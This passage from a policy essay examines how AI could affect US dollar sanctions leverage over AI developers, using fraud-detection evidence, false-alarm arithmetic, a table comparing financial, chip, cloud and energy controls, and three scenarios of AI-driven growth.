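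There is some evidence of this in ordinary crime. In November 2024 FinCEN warned that criminals were using AI to fake identity documents and get past banks' checks, and reported that suspected cases had been rising since 2023. These cases mostly involved fraud, so it remains unclear how much sanctioned networks use AI.

Banks use AI too, and Agarwala cites reports that it saves JPMorgan about $1.5 billion a year by preventing fraud. Fraud is an easier problem than sanctions evasion because victims complain, so the bank learns which payments it should have stopped. When a front company succeeds in buying servers, no one involved has a reason to complain, so the bank doesn't find out that it missed anything.

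In 2023 the BIS tested machine learning on artificial payment data covering many banks. The best methods found up to three times as many complex laundering schemes as ordinary rules that each bank applied on its own, with up to 80 percent fewer false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million payments are illicit. A system that catches 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of lawful payments produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. With 80 percent fewer false alarms, about one alert in 23 is real. That would save investigators a great deal of time, but they would still have to clear about 2,000 lawful payments.

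The test also relied on sharing data between banks and countries, which privacy laws often prevent. A violator could choose banks in countries that don't share data.

AI will probably help investigators most with large, repeated flows like Iran's oil money, which leave patterns to learn from, and much less with a single purchase. Even if a model forges a perfect bill of lading, investigators can still check whether the ship reached port and the goods exist. Faster detection won't shorten FinCEN's comment periods or the time a court takes.

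### Growth elsewhere and less trade

The dollar's other supports depend on the size of the American economy, and AI could change that size too. In July 2026 Warsh predicted that AI would make the United States a "big winner in the medium-term", according to The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely ‘big winner’ in AI race* (2026). Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, in *AI And Central Banking* (2025), described two possibilities, gradual adoption and an economic revolution, and thought it was too early to tell which would happen.

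If growth comes to depend mostly on compute and electricity, other countries could gain on the United States. China already generates more than twice as much electricity, although it has fewer advanced chips. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the faster one will be nearly twice as large after ten years. But size alone would not make its currency widely used, since the US economy became larger than Britain's decades before the dollar passed sterling as the leading international currency.

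AI and robotics might also let countries make more goods at home. The Malaysian bank in an earlier example would drop a laboratory's suppliers if it saw more than a one-in-eighty chance of losing its dollar business. If domestic factories replaced enough imports to halve that business, the threshold would rise to one in forty. But a country that made its own goods might still import chips, compute or software, and pay for them in dollars.

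### Finance compared with chips, cloud services and energy

If AI makes dollar leverage less reliable, governments could rely more on the physical inputs to AI.

| Point of control | Who controls it now | What they can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar clearing | The United States | Foreign sales, loans and insurance | Payments inside China, and banks that don't need dollars |
| Advanced chips | Mainly the United States and Taiwan | New clusters | Installed chips, and chips made in China |
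| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Growth in a rival's chip production | Machines already running |
| Cloud services | Mainly American companies and their host states | A rented training run, within days | Clusters the violator owns |
| Energy | The state where the data centre is | Any cluster on its own territory | A state that backs the violator |

Control over cloud services takes effect fastest, and control over chipmaking equipment probably lasts longest. Energy gives outsiders almost no control, though energy use can be evidence of a hidden data centre.

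Hardware controls can deter firms that have little to lose from dollar sanctions. Suppose a small data-centre operator earns $3 million a year from a violator. Its dollar access is worth $1 million, and its future supply of American-designed chips is worth $30 million. Threatening only its dollar access would not deter the operator, because it would come out $2 million ahead even if it were certain to lose that access. If it could lose the chips as well, it should drop the violator once it sees more than about a 10 percent chance of losing both.

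Financial sanctions in turn help with firms that never handle chips, such as a leasing company that owns the servers, an insurer, or a broker in Hong Kong who finds a reseller. Chip controls therefore seem more useful alongside dollar leverage than in place of it.

China could weaken both kinds of leverage at once, though, by offering the same operator renminbi loans and Huawei chips. The operator would then have less to lose if Washington cut off its access to dollars and U.S. chips.

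### Three possible futures

Federal Reserve staff have begun to study AI scenarios, which Fed Chair Warsh said were not forecasts, according to Sabah's *Ekonomide dengeler değişebilir! Fed Başkanı Warsh'tan 3 yapay zeka senaryosu* (2026). In one, AI raises growth and workers share the gains. In another, AI raises growth but many people lose their jobs. Dollar leverage depends more on how many countries gain than on how each shares the gains at home.

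The table uses the earlier formula to compare three cases. Its inputs are guesses chosen to show the direction of change. For comparison, a 90 percent share and an s of 3 give a cost of 3.2 times.

| | AI progress slows | Rapid growth led by the United States | Rapid growth in several blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share controlled by the US and its allies | 85% | 95% | 60% |
| Ease of switching, s | 3 | 4 | 4 |
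| Cost of services after a cut-off | 2.6 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Likely strength | Moderate to strong | Strong over third parties | Weak outside the American bloc |
| Rough time scale | Slow decline over 10 to 20 years | Lasts at least 5 to 10 years | Could weaken within 3 to 7 years |
| Early sign | The dollar and Treasuries fall together in a share crash, and foreign buyers stay away | Foreign firms borrow dollars to pay for long compute contracts | Firms outside China sign compute contracts with each other in renminbi |

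If AI progress slows, share prices may fall sharply, but the dollar's rivals will still have their old problems. The IMF's *2025 External Sector Report* (2025) found that the monetary system had stayed centred on the dollar for decades despite enormous changes elsewhere. Slower progress would also help enforcement, because sanctions that take a year to work would be more likely to take effect before a laboratory finished its next system.

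Rapid growth led by the United States would make both dollar access and breaking the agreement more valuable. If the large bank's dollar access doubled in value to $10 billion, a 2 percent chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of $200 million. A violator would have to add about $180 million a year to the bank's profit to keep the bank serving it, up from $80 million. That is a lot for a start-up, but very little for a state that expects the system to add $100 billion a year to its economy. Washington could still frighten banks and suppliers but fail to deter the state.

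If China led in AI instead, dollar leverage would weaken more slowly than China's economy grew. Foreign firms would want Chinese compute, and sellers could ask for renminbi, but savers might still hesitate to keep money in China because of its capital controls. Removing those controls would be a much stronger sign to Washington that its leverage was weakening than another record year of renminbi payments through CIPS.

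Dollar leverage would be weakest if AI-driven growth were spread across several blocs. The United States, China and perhaps a group of Gulf or European states would each have their own chips, power and payment systems, and software would make it cheap to move between them. Each bloc could still cut off a violator that depended on its banks, but the violator would need only one bloc to take its side. The agreement would therefore work only if all the blocs had promised in advance to act against their own banks and suppliers.
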